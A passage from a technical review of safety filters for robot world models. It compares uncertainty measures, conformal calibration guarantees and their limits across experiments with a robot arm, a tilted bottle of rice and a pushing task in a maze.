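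Disagreement can also be low when the model is wrong, as *Biased Dreams* showed for long rollouts. In a simple case from Cao and Bansal, a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery area that was not in the training data, and UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Their own filter uses an error it can observe after each step: the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new camera image. Recent errors determine a radius, and the filter uses the lowest value V within that radius of the next prediction. This resembles the worst-cost measure, but it covers a region of nearby states instead of a list of branches. The radius grows when errors exceed it more often than the target of one step in five, and shrinks otherwise.

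The guarantee is weak. With the settings used on the real robot, there is at least a 75% probability that errors exceed the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. The guarantee limits prediction errors rather than failures, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, although the filter's interventions may make the new runs differ.

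The hardware results are stronger. A robot arm carried a tomato in a dustpan and had to drop it into a bin, and the researchers compared four filters in 480 runs that replayed recorded actions. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, the proposed filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other three. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the others.

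However, a large error doesn't always mean the model is wrong. If a model correctly gives two outcomes equal probability but samples the one that doesn't occur, the error is still large. In one run, the tomato's chaotic bouncing caused a spike in the error.

The shape of the region is another problem. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, also draw a region around a single prediction, but they use it to plan. They calibrate an ellipsoid that should contain each step's error, work out where the errors could take the robot over the whole plan, and accept only plans that stay safe throughout. For a total risk of 5% over ten steps, each ellipsoid may fail only 0.5% of the time, which requires at least 199 calibration examples. The guarantee assumes that errors during use follow the same distribution as those in calibration.

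If an object lands near −1 or +1, any such region that covers both branches also covers everything between them. If there is an obstacle in the middle, both methods would reject an action that is safe in both cases, much as Huang's robot took a detour because of the single Gaussian. Using a separate region around each branch would exclude the gap.

### What a threshold cannot fix

In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, two possible futures looked the same at first. A robot had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. With only a camera, the world model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues then used 50 recorded spills to set a conformal threshold with a target miss rate of 12%. This lowered the alarm threshold to a predicted spill probability of 2% with the camera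 alone, compared with 24% when the robot also had a touch sensor.

| Sensors | Fallback with a full bottle | Fallback with an empty bottle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 86% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 86% | 40% |

The filter missed 14% of spills both with and without the touch sensor, close to the target. But with only the camera, it stopped the robot almost as often when the bottle was empty as when there would have been a spill. Calibration made the camera-only filter safe by making it reject nearly every action. Only the touch sensor helped it distinguish spills from empty bottles. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

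World models sometimes discard safety-relevant information that is in the image. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the world model's own latent state never distinguished the two scenes in a pair. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, distinguished them in 86% of pairs. With this second filter, the ball reached 72% of goals, the same as without any filter. The share of episodes that ended with the ball hitting a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended with it hitting the block fell from 11% to 1%.

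The filter that could not detect the block missed 1.8% of all dangerous actions, within the 2% target, but it missed 15.3% of those in which the block caused the danger. A conformal guarantee applies to the average miss rate over all the dangers in the calibration data, so a designer should also check the miss rate for each kind of danger.

The guarantee also applies only to actions like those in the calibration data. In the maze, these were random pushes. A planner instead searches for actions that the world model predicts will turn out well, and it may favour actions whose danger the model fails to predict. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work.
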